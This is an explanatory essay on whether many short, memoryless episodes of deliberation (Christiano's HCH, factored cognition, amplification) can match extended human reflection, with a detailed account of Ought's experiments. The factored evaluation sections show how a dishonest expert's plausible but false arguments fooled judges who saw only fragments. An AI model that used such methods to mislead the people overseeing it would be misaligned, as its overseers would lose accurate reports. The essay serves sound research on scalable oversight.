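# Can many short episodes of deliberation match extended human reflection?

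## What is being compared, and why would anyone keep deliberation short?

Decomposed deliberation splits a hard question into parts, and each part goes to a person who thinks about it briefly and passes a written result to others. In extended reflection, the more familiar alternative, the same person or community thinks about the question continuously for months or years. Decomposed deliberation was developed by researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems beneficial and under control. They wanted a kind of reasoning that machines could learn in small pieces and that could still handle questions too large for any one person, including some moral questions. It is still an open problem whether decomposed deliberation can match extended reflection. The answer depends partly on what people working in short shifts can do and partly on what a long period of moral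 thought is for.

### One question, two ways of thinking

One example is the question of how much weight people today should give to the interests of people who will live thousands of years from now.

Suppose one woman spends a year, or about 2,000 working hours, on the question of whether future benefits should count for less than present ones. She reads economists who discount future benefits and philosophers who hold that a person's date of birth matters no more than her place of birth. She settles on a principle, finds that it implies something she can't accept, and has to revise either the principle or her reaction to the case. Philosophers call the end point of this process reflective equilibrium, the state in which her moral principles and her judgements about particular cases fit together. She drops the subject for August and comes back to it in September, perhaps with a better idea.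 Psychologists use the term incubation for the effect of such a break on the chance of solving a problem. By winter she also has tacit knowledge, which she uses but cannot fully put into words, such as a feel for which arguments will fail under scrutiny.

The same 2,000 hours could instead be divided among 12,000 people who think for ten minutes each. Each person contributes one episode, a bounded stretch of thinking that lasts from minutes to a day and starts with no memory of the earlier work. The person who receives the original question can't answer it in ten minutes, so he writes smaller questions for others. He might ask what reasons economists give for discounting, and whether a harm matters less merely because it happens later. Several steps further down, someone receives only the question "What is 1.01 to the power of 1,000?" and replies that it is about 21,000. She doesn't know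 that the original question is about ethics, or that, at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, her answer means one death today counts for as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now. Her answer goes back up to someone who has ten minutes to decide what to make of it.

Her piece of arithmetic is a self-contained sub-task, one that a person can solve without knowing the wider task it serves. According to the factored cognition hypothesis, people can solve complex cognitive tasks by breaking them recursively into small, self-contained sub-tasks. This plainly works for the arithmetic, but it is much less clear that it works for deciding whether the figure of 21,000 is a reason to give up discounting, because that judgement may draw on everything else the woman with a year to spend has read. The time a newcomer needs to understand enough of such a task to contribute is called its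 context cost. If part of a question has a context cost longer than one episode, and nobody finds a way to divide that part further, adding more people doesn't help.

### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, described an idealised version in January 2016. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could use the machine himself. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called the resulting tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, suggested the recursive acronym.

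This process can end only if each Hugh answers what he can and splits the rest into smaller questions. If each Hugh hands his question on unchanged, the tree grows forever and nobody does any work. Given a mathematical conjecture, the Hugh at the top might see that he could prove it if he had three lemmas, and ask for each lemma separately. The copy who receives one of them may need lemmas of his own, and the splitting continues until the claims are simple enough to prove on the spot. Each copy then passes his proof back up to the Hugh who asked for it.

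Nobody can build HCH, because it needs unlimited copies of one person. Christiano offered it as a definition of what someone would conclude after thinking long and well, an idea people often appeal to but leave vague. It was the most precise definition he knew, though he granted that it had plenty of problems. The hope is that the tree's answers would resemble those of one person who had thought for a very long time.

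Capability amplification is a related but more practical proposal. A weaker agent works with many copies of itself to form a more capable system (Paul Christiano, 2019, *Capability amplification*). In Christiano's example, a question-answering system cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person with access to the system asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. Together they have answered a question the system could not answer alone, and the combined process can then serve as the building block for another round. Under some simple assumptions, repeating this indefinitely converges on something very similar to HCH.

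The procedure is allowed to be very inefficient. Christiano allows up to a day of work to improve on an agent that runs in one second. In the example of the 12,000 people, their total hours equal the year-long thinker's only to make the two easier to compare. A defender of short episodes could use a million people, or machines that imitate them, and still claim success if the answer is good.

Ought, a research non-profit, began an experimental programme on the question in 2018, and the textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, credits it with the term "factored cognition". Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains the term through a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes and a computer, and you may delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have fifteen minutes each but run so fast that their answers arrive immediately. Each copy then gets 100 assistants of its own. One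 layer of assistants provides about 25 hours of thought. Two layers provide about 2,500 hours, already more than the woman's year, and three provide more than 250,000, or roughly 126 working years. All of this thinking happens in fifteen-minute pieces, and most of the copies never see the whole problem.

Proposals differ widely on how long an episode should last. Programmers in an experiment in the autumn of 2018 had ten minutes each. Christiano considers an hour for the human whose abilities are to be amplified, and eight hours or a day for whoever puts the amplified answer together. In an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky recalls that Christiano had challenged him to name a bottleneck that such a system couldn't pass. The one he named involves copies of a starting agent that run for "at most one cumulative day", so an agent can't pick up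 tomorrow where it left off today. In ten minutes a person may only just manage to read a complicated task description, while a day is enough to work through a long article and challenge its arguments. Even a day is short for serious study. Christiano asks how people who have never met calculus, and who have only one day each, could jointly write a very good textbook on general relativity, and he thinks this sounds like a hard problem.

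### Two separate reasons for stopping early

One reason to keep episodes short is that a machine-learning system needs a signal of how well it is doing, and for many important tasks nobody can supply one. There is no answer key for designing a city's transit system, for example, and no one can check a proposed design at a glance. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) proposes that people demonstrate how to break such a task into simpler ones. A system trained on the small steps can then help with somewhat larger ones, and so on. At that stage, OpenAI had tried this only on toy problems. CeSIA applies the same idea to a question closer to ethics, how to invest $100,000 to do the most social good. Nobody can label the right answer, but some parts of the problem do have a clear training signal.

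The method teaches a machine from many records of people thinking, and those records have to be short because long ones take too much time to collect. A thousand examples of ten-minute work take about 167 hours, or a month of one person's time. If each example took ten years instead, a thousand would require 10,000 years of human labour, and the first would arrive a decade after the project starts.

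A decent objection to this is that a machine that eventually learns only from questions and final answers could just as well learn from a small team that spends a week on each question and talks freely. Such a team would surely be more efficient than a tree of strangers. But the team can only supply answers it is able to reach, while a tree can in principle keep growing. A tree also leaves a written record of its steps. Ought's 2022 primer *Factored Cognition* relies on this second point, and treats decomposition as a prerequisite for making the reasoning of language models explicit enough for people to supervise.

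The other reason to keep episodes short is to protect people from value corruption, and it would apply even if nobody wanted to train a machine. Value corruption is a change in someone's values that they would reject on reflection, caused by manipulation, error or unusual circumstances. A year of thought gives it plenty of time to happen. The woman in the example may join a persuasive group of friends, or read material written to manipulate people like her. She may also reason her way, through a series of plausible steps, to a view that would have horrified her in January. By December she would struggle to notice the change, because the values she would judge it by have changed too.

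There are fewer chances to corrupt someone who reads one page, thinks for ten minutes and then stops than someone who deliberates for longer. She carries nothing forward in her head, and whatever she passes on is written down where others can inspect it. This assumes that hardly any naturally occurring page could corrupt a sensible reader's values within an hour. That seems fair, but it is less reassuring if an adversary chooses the page. The whole process could also be unsafe even if each episode is safe, because the episodes exchange messages.

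The two reasons for keeping deliberation short are independent, though people who discuss these proposals sometimes conflate them. If ten-year records of human thought became cheap to collect, the argument from data would disappear but the argument from protection would remain, and a reliable way to shield a long thinker from manipulation and drift would have the opposite effect. The two reasons also have different implications for how long deliberation should last. Data gets more expensive with every extra minute, whatever the person is reading. The risk of corruption depends at least as much on what she is exposed to, so a month alone in a good library may be safer than an hour with a skilled propagandist.

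Protection matters most for the long reflection, which the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed. This is a period, possibly a very long one, in which humanity has made itself reasonably safe from catastrophe and works out carefully what is worth pursuing before it takes irreversible steps, such as fixing its institutions permanently or settling other star systems. Later generations can notice ordinary moral mistakes and at least partly correct them, but a mistake at the end of the long reflection might be impossible to correct. Longer thought is supposed to make the conclusion more trustworthy, yet it also allows more time for manipulation and drift. That is a reason to ask whether a civilisation could get the benefits of long thought from short, protected episodes.

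### Three things "match" could mean

The strictest standard requires the short thinkers to reach the same answer as the long reflector. If the woman concludes that distant people count as much as present ones, and the 12,000 conclude that distant people count half as much, the 12,000 have failed by this standard. But another careful person who spent a year on the question might have agreed with the 12,000. A disagreement between a tree of short thinkers and one long reflector is therefore hard to interpret until we know how often long reflectors agree with each other.

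Equal quality is a looser standard, because it allows the answers to differ so long as neither is worse. Christiano uses a similar standard, under which one way of answering questions is at least as good as another if we are "at least as happy" with it in any situation likely to arise in practice. "Any situation" is demanding. If the short thinkers do better on questions about policy and worse on questions about personal loyalty, neither process is at least as good as the other, so the definition doesn't rank them. A commenter on Christiano's post suggested averaging over the situations one expects, which would rank the two but could hide a terrible result in a rare case. It also matters who "we" are. A programming puzzle has one correct number, which a website will confirm, so the same answer and an equally good answer are nearly the same thing. There is no such check on how much weight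 to give future people, and a person's verdict on which answer is better may itself depend on how long she has thought about it.

The last standard is that the answer be good enough for a stated purpose. A government choosing between two designs for a nuclear waste store needs to know that people in the distant future count substantially, but it may not need to know whether their weight should be a half or one. Someone who uses short episodes to check an AI system's proposed actions may need only a reliable warning when an action is seriously wrong. Such a standard can be far easier to meet than equal quality. It can also be harder, because a purpose such as settling humanity's values for good might require a better answer than a year of one person's thought has ever produced. People disagree about which of the three standards a proposal has to meet, and a result can satisfy one without satisfying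 the others.

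## Why might many short episodes add up to long thought?

Nobody thinks about one question for a year without stopping. Someone who spends 2,000 hours on the interests of future people works in perhaps 250 sittings of eight hours, and between them they sleep, eat and forget things. They resume work from a notebook, a half-finished draft and a pile of reading. Their long reflection already looks a bit like a series of short episodes connected by written notes. If that description is fair, decomposed deliberation mostly differs in having a new thinker continue from the notes.

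### Notes from an earlier self

People routinely break up tasks at every scale, from cooking dinner (choose a recipe, buy the ingredients, prepare the food) to completing a doctorate, as Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) describe in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*. Unbroken attention can't be what makes long thought valuable, because nobody sustains it throughout a long period of thought.

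But on Monday the woman has more than her notebook. Suppose Friday's last line is "discounting: same trouble as the bridge case". It reminds her of the case, the afternoon she spent on it, and several ways round it that didn't work. A stranger would have only the seven words. For the note to be useful to him, it would have to contain everything it reminds her of, and she would first have to know what that is. People rarely write down the ideas they dropped after thirty seconds, or how sure they were of the ones they kept. Her tacit knowledge isn't in the notebook either.

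A fairer comparison is with a scholar who loses all memory of her project at the end of every sitting. How well she would do depends heavily on the length of each sitting. At 250 words a minute, she can read 1,250 words, about three pages, in half of a ten-minute sitting, and everything learned so far has to fit in those pages. If she has an eight-hour day and reads for half of it, she can take in 60,000 words, the length of a short book. An index helps, and Christiano's more elaborate schemes give people a large shared memory and let them pass each other pointers to parts of it, so nobody has to read everything. But she would still have to guess from the index which of a thousand pages bears on her question.

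The comparison partly supports the case for short episodes, because thought plainly survives interruption and writing preserves much of it. But it gives no reason to think that thought also survives the loss of memory. To show that, a defender of short episodes has to argue that anything important that happens in a person's head over 1,000 days could also happen in ten minutes with a good enough note.

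### Is there a threshold above which more steps are enough?

A more ambitious argument comes from computing. A very simple computer can play chess, but a pocket calculator that only does arithmetic never will, however long it runs. A machine that can read and write memory, and choose its next step based on what it reads, can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Computer scientists call such a machine universal.

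According to the universality argument, people above some threshold of ability can reach any conclusion that long thought would reach if they take enough thinking steps, because they can follow instructions, notice gaps and ask useful questions. Extra episodes don't help people below the threshold. For example, a thousand people who can't follow a proof won't manage it by taking turns.

Christiano sets out a strong form of this idea in *Universality and security amplification*. He imagines restricting people so that each can respond only to the billion most common queries. A giant lookup table of their responses could then replace them. If the restricted people are still universal, consulting the table often enough would "produce arbitrarily sophisticated behavior". He points out that if humans are universal at all, some such table must exist, because it could cover every question a human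 can articulate in a lifetime. He thinks finding a small one probably requires a better understanding of intelligence. He expects a small table to contain something closer to the process by which people work on philosophical questions than the answers to them.

The history of science is some evidence that humans with plenty of time can work out nearly anything, but scientists live for decades and spend years on their subjects. Decomposed deliberation needs the same to be true of people who work for ten minutes at a time and start afresh each time, and Christiano leaves open whether it is. His essay *Towards formalizing universality* begins by asking whether large enough teams can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some kinds of reasoning work even though humans can't understand them.

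He also tries to define what success would be, using what he calls ascription universality. Suppose an onlooker with expectations E compares a question-answering system, whose expectations are E₁, with some simpler rival, whose expectations are E₂. The system dominates the rival if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of expectations,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

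In the running example, the 12,000 short thinkers are the system, the woman is the rival, and X is the number of people a leaking waste store will harm. They estimate 40 million and she estimates 60 million. If they dominate her, an onlooker who hears both figures should still expect 40 million. Dominance is more demanding than equal quality, because it requires that her year of thought add nothing to their estimate. It also depends on the onlooker, since they don't dominate her from his point of view if he knows something that they don't.

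A tree of short thinkers could plausibly pass this test against some rivals. Christiano considers a program that makes good predictions by deduction from rules of thumb, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". The people in the tree can check what each rule would have predicted in past cases against what happened. If the rules did well, the people can adopt them and repeat the program's deductions in small steps. A program that predicts Bob's behaviour by simulating his room atom by atom is harder to match, because somebody in the tree has to discover which facts about atoms are facts about Bob.

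Other abilities can't be broken into smaller tasks at all. A person who has learned French from examples may be able to translate a sentence only by reading the whole of it. Christiano would split the sentence up anyway and accept a worse translation. He grants that after enough rounds the group may know no French and just recommend a dictionary, and that it will never solve some problems that individual humans can solve. He thinks this may be acceptable if the group learns to make good use of outside information, including human experts. That is a retreat from the claim that people thinking briefly can together reach whatever one person can by thinking at length, because the group may now need that person's help.

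In his earlier essay on capability amplification, Christiano gives an artificial case with an exact limit. A person's brain holds a random rule that assigns 0 or 1 to any string of bits. She receives one bit per second, and nobody can work out the rule except by asking her. Copies of her who live for 600 seconds can answer for any string of up to 600 bits, but even a billion of them together can't answer for a string of 601. This limit doesn't matter if the rule is noise, but he worries most about a rule that holds useful knowledge, such as how to make accurate predictions. Whether human judgement contains anything like this is an empirical question. *Epistemology of HCH*, an essay on how to interpret Christiano's tree, explains why mathematics alone won't settle it. The tree can be studied as a model of computation, but a human sits at almost every step, so any result depends on her being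 "cooperative", "intelligent" and "reasonable", which nobody knows how to formalise.

Even if amplification succeeded completely, it would work no better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long, as Christiano agreed in his exchange with Yudkowsky. He didn't think this was a strong objection, because he expects humans, even those with only a short time, to converge eventually on good enough answers. That is a reasonable reply to doubts about the value of long thought, but it doesn't resolve doubts about short episodes, because it assumes that people with only a short time will converge.

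### A brain run by clerks

One argument for short episodes comes close to a proof. With enough paper, a row of clerks with a rulebook could carry out any computation. Each clerk reads a symbol, looks up the rule for it, writes another symbol and passes the sheet on, which takes a few seconds and requires no memory of earlier work. If what happens in a brain is computable, the clerks could carry out the woman's whole year of thought, neuron by neuron, and the last clerk would write down her conclusion. They would match her even by the strictest standard, which is giving the same answer.

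Clerks working in short episodes would be slow. If a second of brain activity takes 10¹⁵ elementary steps and a clerk completes 600 steps in a ten-minute episode, reproducing that second would take about 1.7 trillion episodes. But the claim that short episodes can add up to long thought doesn't depend on their being efficient, and computers could replace the clerks.

The argument proves too little for a different reason. Somebody has to give the clerks the rulebook and a description of the woman's brain on 1 January. The clerks don't know that they are simulating anyone, or that the subject is ethics, and none of them directs the process or could explain what is good about its conclusion. If the simulated woman falls in with a manipulative crowd in March and loses her judgement, the clerks will faithfully simulate that too. Short episodes were supposed to protect people from this, but they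 don't here, because the paperwork still carries out a year of continuous thought. Records of the clerks' work would also be of little use for training, since a machine would learn from them only how to look up rules.

Limiting the length of each episode does not limit what a system of people can compute. But a defender of short episodes needs a system in which the people's own understanding steers the work, and Yudkowsky's objections to Christiano start from the suspicion that no such system exists. Christiano accepted that well-meaning people can together carry out a process with bad aims. He attributed the remaining disagreement to differing views on how far cognitive work can be divided, and hoped that experiments on simple tasks would resolve it.

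### What fits in a tree six levels deep

Suppose the person who receives the original question writes five sub-questions, each recipient writes five more, and so on until there are six levels below the root. The number of episodes is

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,531.

At ten minutes each, that is about 3,255 hours of labour, over one and a half times the woman's year. But if everyone writes all five questions at once, any path from the root to the bottom passes through only seven people, so no chain of thought is longer than 70 minutes. The people at the bottom level do four-fifths of the labour. If every answer is 100 words long, they write about 1.6 million words in total, and the person at the root reads 500.

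Three more levels would lengthen the chain to 100 minutes and raise the total labour to about 407,000 hours. Alternatively, people could ask their questions one at a time and let each depend on the answer to the last. A discovery in one branch could then influence the next, but only through the person asking, who has two minutes per sub-question to write it, read the answer and decide what to ask next. If each person asks only one sub-question, the tree becomes the relay of notes again, and the chain can be any length.

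Those at the bottom also know very little about what they are contributing to, and Christiano intends this. He wants each sub-question to be simpler than its parent, so that the people lower down are harder to manipulate. He measures a question's complexity by how unlikely a person is to come up with it at random. On his provisional definition, someone given one of a parent question's five sub-questions should have at most a one in ten chance of guessing the parent. Over six levels, the chance of tracing a question back to the root falls to about one in a million.

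Many questions meet these conditions. If a company wants to know whether any of its 15,625 contracts contains an illegal clause, each reader needs only one contract and a definition, and each person combining answers needs only five yes-or-no answers. Working out who wins a board game with six moves left and five legal options at each move is similar. Each person asks about the five positions that could come next and reports a win if any of them is lost for the opponent. In both cases, a person can state each sub-question without explaining what came before it, and the rule for combining the answers is simple.

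Some very long chains of reasoning can also be checked in short episodes, provided somebody has already worked through them. Suppose the woman had written down where she stood every ten minutes, which makes 12,000 notes in a year. The person at the root receives her first note, her last note and four from in between, and asks five others to check one stretch each. They divide their stretches in the same way. The bottom level has 15,625 places, more than enough to check every ten-minute step she took, so a tree with a depth of 70 minutes can check a year of thought. Complexity theorists use much the same method to turn very long computations into shallow trees. It works as long as the state of the computation at any moment fits in a small memory, which in the woman's case is a short note. The checkers would also have to be extremely reliable. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing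 a flaw that its checker misses, the chance that the whole record is free of missed flaws is about 30 per cent.

The tree could not have found her reasoning this way, because nobody knows what the intermediate notes contain until someone has done the thinking. Knowing a good intermediate point makes a search much smaller. A planner with five options at each of six steps has 15,625 routes to try. If he knows the right halfway point, he can do two searches of three steps each, with 250 routes in total.

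Correa and colleagues model this trade-off by penalizing a planner for both the length of the route and the computing time spent finding it. In their small navigation example, a subgoal at the midpoint reduced the computing time for two systematic search methods but increased it for a random walk, which often reaches the goal without passing through the midpoint. In their experiment with 806 people and 30 networks, the subgoals people chose agreed best with betweenness centrality, a measure of how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places. Nobody can work that out from one corner of the network, so choosing good subgoals takes some view of the whole. The participants also planned alone and didn't have to explain their subgoals to anyone, whereas people in the tree must fit that explanation into the same ten minutes they have for thinking.

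For the question about future people, then, a tree could collect every argument that economists give for discounting, or test one proposed principle against thousands of cases. But when the principle fails, the woman revises it, and the revised version gets different cases wrong, ones she could not have listed in January. If she needs forty revisions, each prompted by the failure of the last, nobody at the root of the tree can write the fortieth question in the first ten minutes.

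## What did Ought's experiments with time-limited people find?

Christiano hoped that experiments on simple tasks would show how far people can divide up cognitive work. By mid-2018 Ought had run only informal tests with one user at a time. It was planning a first trial with about five people, who would each see only their own part of a question, to get low-effort evidence of how much harder this makes it to break a question down. Over the next year and a half it tried several ways of dividing work among people. The participants solved a few problems and failed at many more, and it is often hard to tell what caused the failures.

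### Ten minutes each on a programming puzzle

In the Relay experiment, from September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers took ten-minute turns at puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematical insight and a working program. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The answer is 190,569,291, which is too many to list by hand. The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over the notes and code, and the turns continued until someone produced an answer the website accepted. Ben Goldhaber led the project with input from Owain Evans and the Ought team, based on an idea from Buck Shlegeris.

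Working alone, one of these players would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem. Together they started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. That result is less bad than it sounds, because they spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem, which is no more than one person might have needed. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. A relay that took three times as long as a lone programmer would have run out of turns on many of them. Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison, and concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than solo work at problems of this kind.

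The individual chains are more informative than the total. On a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. On another, A Scoop of Blancmange, they came within 0.00000001 of the right answer, which Project Euler counts as wrong. The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on Pandigital Step Numbers and made substantial progress. But one line of their program handled the first digit of each number incorrectly, and nobody had fixed it by the end of the last turn. The correction would have taken seconds, but finding the mistake required understanding both the problem and a large program written by strangers, which nobody managed in ten minutes.

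One participant remembered opening a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. On a few problems, reading the document took the whole turn. The same participant made the most progress when someone earlier in the chain had left a well-defined job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. A programmer can write that test in ten minutes without knowing what the primes are for, while hunting for a bug is usually not so self-contained. The participant also found the relay much like returning to a project of one's own after a break, and bad notes made both harder.

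Players began to adapt. Some used square brackets and strikethrough to mark which notes later players should read and which they could skip, and some spent a turn tidying up instead of programming. But Ought found that people usually needed several attempts before they stopped trying to get as far as they could themselves and started making the next player's work easier. Skill also varied a lot, and some participants couldn't have solved the problems alone even with unlimited time. A chain that includes them may fail for reasons unrelated to the ten-minute limit.

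The four successes are also ambiguous because, by one second-hand account, a strong player would sometimes ignore the notes and solve the entire problem in a single turn. A success of this kind comes from one player's ability rather than from dividing the work.

### Splitting up a reading test

Relay players could organise their work however they liked. In Mosaic, a web app that Ought built in 2018, people had to work in a tree like Christiano's HCH, where each person could see only their own part.

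Late that year, Ought used Mosaic in seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In all but one session they answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, and they generally had 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one or two hours, so participants finished only a few.

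Ought wasn't discouraged, and reported that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the same people could learn to answer SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. It also suspected that a reading test hadn't reached the hardest part of the problem, so it might not have learned much from success either.

The 90-second limit made people frantic, which may have made the task needlessly hard. Ought came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. This was sensible, since a short time limit needlessly penalises slow readers. But participants in the later experiments saw very little of the problem and weren't necessarily short of time. Their results therefore tell us more about whether people can work without the wider context than about whether ten minutes is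 long enough to think.

Ought also introduced people it called oracles, who had full background information and as much time as they needed. The oracles answered the sub-questions that looked easy to break down, leaving the doubtful ones to the time-limited participants. This saved a great deal of labour, but it meant that nobody tested whether the easy-looking sub-questions could be answered by breaking them down.

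### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019 Ought switched its participants from dividing up the work of answering a question to dividing up the work of deciding which of two answers was better. Ought calls the new task factored evaluation. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. If experts can already answer a question well, there is little point in reproducing their answer piece by piece. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Trees that produced answers had also become extremely large for any task of interest. And a machine that can't copy a human demonstration exactly needs feedback on which of its own attempts is better, which comparing two answers provides.

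In a typical experiment, a judge had to decide what a writer for the music magazine Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, or a little over 100 words, and so never saw the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One gave an honest answer and the other a plausible but wrong one, and the judge didn't know which was which. The experts could argue however they liked but couldn't lie about quotations or where they appeared in the text. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each one, and a different judge chose between their answers in the same way, asking more questions if necessary. Eventually a judge had to choose without asking any.

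If the honest expert won consistently, even against a very capable opponent, then people who see almost nothing of a problem could supervise people who know far more about it. By October 2019, Ought hadn't shown that this worked reliably. In one extreme case, 22 participants completed 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions over more than two months, and nobody had chosen an answer to the original question. Ought then tried a version in which the two experts agreed to argue over a single branch and conceded the others. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a passage, so Ought also began giving the same work to several people and letting them vote.

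Ought had also expected good strategies to emerge as participants competed, as they do among players of a new game. Many of the strategies that emerged depended on the particular rules or on the texts being album reviews. Ought concluded that a few people would have to spend concentrated time devising strategies, "not intermittent time here and there". Short episodes may therefore not fully replace long thought, because even if people can carry out a good breakdown of a problem in small pieces, someone may need to think about the problem for a long time to design it.

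### One step of an argument at a time

For its last study of this kind, published in January 2020, Ought dropped the live questioning. Participants judged ready-made arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews, and each saw only one step at a time.

An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The claim had to be at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then built a case for the claim, whether or not it was true. In the fullest version, called depth 2, several subclaims supported the main claim and quotations from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert picked out other quotations that might undermine each step.

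The judges never saw the review. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. At depth 1, quotations supported the main claim directly, and at depth 0 judges saw only the claim. At least four people rated every step, and an argument passed only if all its steps passed.

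Ought analysed 2,722 individual judgements and 49 of these arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. It measured success by precision (the share of accepted claims that were true), recall (the share of true claims accepted) and accuracy (the share of all claims classified correctly).

| Depth and rule for passing a step | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0, best rule | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
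| Depth 1, best rule | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2, best rule | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Depth 2, 25th-percentile rating above 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Depth 2, median rating above 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The judges couldn't guess the answers when they saw only the claims, at depth 0. Their median rating was 50 per cent for both true and false claims. So when the arguments helped, it was because of their content.

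At depth 2 the best rule accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected the other 14 true claims. Its accuracy was 0.69, compared with 0.51 for calling every claim false. The rule failed a step if the first percentile of the judges' ratings was below 23 per cent. With seven or eight judges, the first percentile is roughly the lowest rating, so the most sceptical judge in effect decided whether a step failed.

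Ought chose this rule after seeing the data, because it had the highest recall among rules with a precision above 0.80. A rule chosen this way will usually do worse on new arguments, and few of the alternatives did nearly as well. With a more ordinary rule, in which a step passes if its 25th-percentile rating is above 50 per cent, precision fell to 0.60. The choice of rule mattered so much because judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

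It isn't clear that the second layer helped. The best rule at depth 1 accepted nine true claims and two false ones, while the best rule at depth 2 accepted ten true claims and one false one. Ought says that its results don't show a significant difference between the two depths, even though some depth-2 judges had more text to work with. The case for large trees of short episodes depends on extra layers letting people handle harder questions, and this study provides no good evidence that they do.

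The design had other flaws, most of which Ought listed itself. The same employee wrote each claim and the argument for it, and was told to pick claims that suited a depth-2 argument, which probably made the task easier than it would be with claims from elsewhere. Some judges also saw several steps of the same argument, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judges who said it had affected them. On the other hand, unclear instructions may have caused some of the disagreement, and better arguments might have persuaded judges of more of the true claims.

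### What the quotations left out

Ought looked closely at the mistakes under the 25th-percentile rule. It counted nine false claims that the process accepted and twelve true ones that it rejected. (Those counts imply a precision of 0.57, not quite the 0.60 in its summary.)

For eight of the nine false claims, judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the rest of the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, described its politically charged reception and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. None of these connected the excitement to the politics, though together they seem to support the claim. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could see the gap but couldn't point it out, because rebuttals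 had to be quotations and no quotation could show that something was missing.

Another false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described them as "rich kids angry at their parents" and mentioned "slumming brats". A judge who sees only those phrases will reasonably think of teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, as various remarks elsewhere in the review suggest. Ought describes the pattern in terms of probabilities:

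P(claim | quotation) > 0.6, but P(claim | quotation and whole review) < 0.1.

Irony and figurative language can have the same effect, since someone who hasn't seen the surrounding text may find the literal reading more plausible. Rebuttals were limited to 200 characters. In some cases a quotation of about 300 characters would have corrected the mistake, but in others the relevant remarks were scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

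Indirect evidence was a problem for six of the twelve true claims that the process rejected. In one review, a paragraph describes Ruth, a decent woman who puts up with other people's nastiness until she snaps. The people she deals with include an old racist at the nursing home where she works and a man in a bar who spoils the plot of her new book. The reviewer never states that the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is clearly positive, so an expert who has to defend that reading with a short quotation can't find one that supports it.

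The judges failed in these cases because they saw only fragments, and a shortage of time had little to do with it. At 250 words a minute, a person can read a 5,000-character review in under four minutes, well within a ten-minute episode.

Letting experts write rebuttals in their own words, as Ought suggested, would solve part of the problem. "They are adults, and one has finished college" takes fewer than 50 characters. A judge who doubts it can ask for support, and one quotation about the college graduate may be enough. This would help less with the paragraph about Ruth. The expert can report that its tone is warm, but a judge who asks for evidence will receive the same unhelpful sentences one at a time, and must either trust the report or read the paragraph. A slightly higher limit would fix that here, but not when a judgement depends on the tone of several books, which take longer than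 an episode to read.

### Why the experiments ended

The January 2020 report described depth-5 trees and claims about entire collections of books as future work. But Ought had already finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, and the report is the last one on human experiments in Ought's list of posts. Evans (2020) announced the results on the discussion site LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The only comment came from Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, who later asked whether this had been the final update and what that implied for the whole approach, but nobody answered him there.

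Ought turned to software for judgemental forecasting, in which people estimate the chances of future events by reasoning about them. When it announced this work, it still described factored cognition and factored evaluation as unproven (Ought, 2020).

Ought gave a fuller explanation in its *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, in August 2022. Choosing a suitable task had seemed about as hard as choosing a suitable way to divide it. Ought could have used essays, test questions, film reviews or forecasts, and had no firm reason to prefer any of them. When an experiment failed, Ought could not easily tell whether the method didn't work or would have worked on a simpler task. The findings seemed brittle and depended heavily on assumptions about the task. Ought therefore stopped the experiments without demonstrating that people can reason in small pieces or convincingly refuting the idea.

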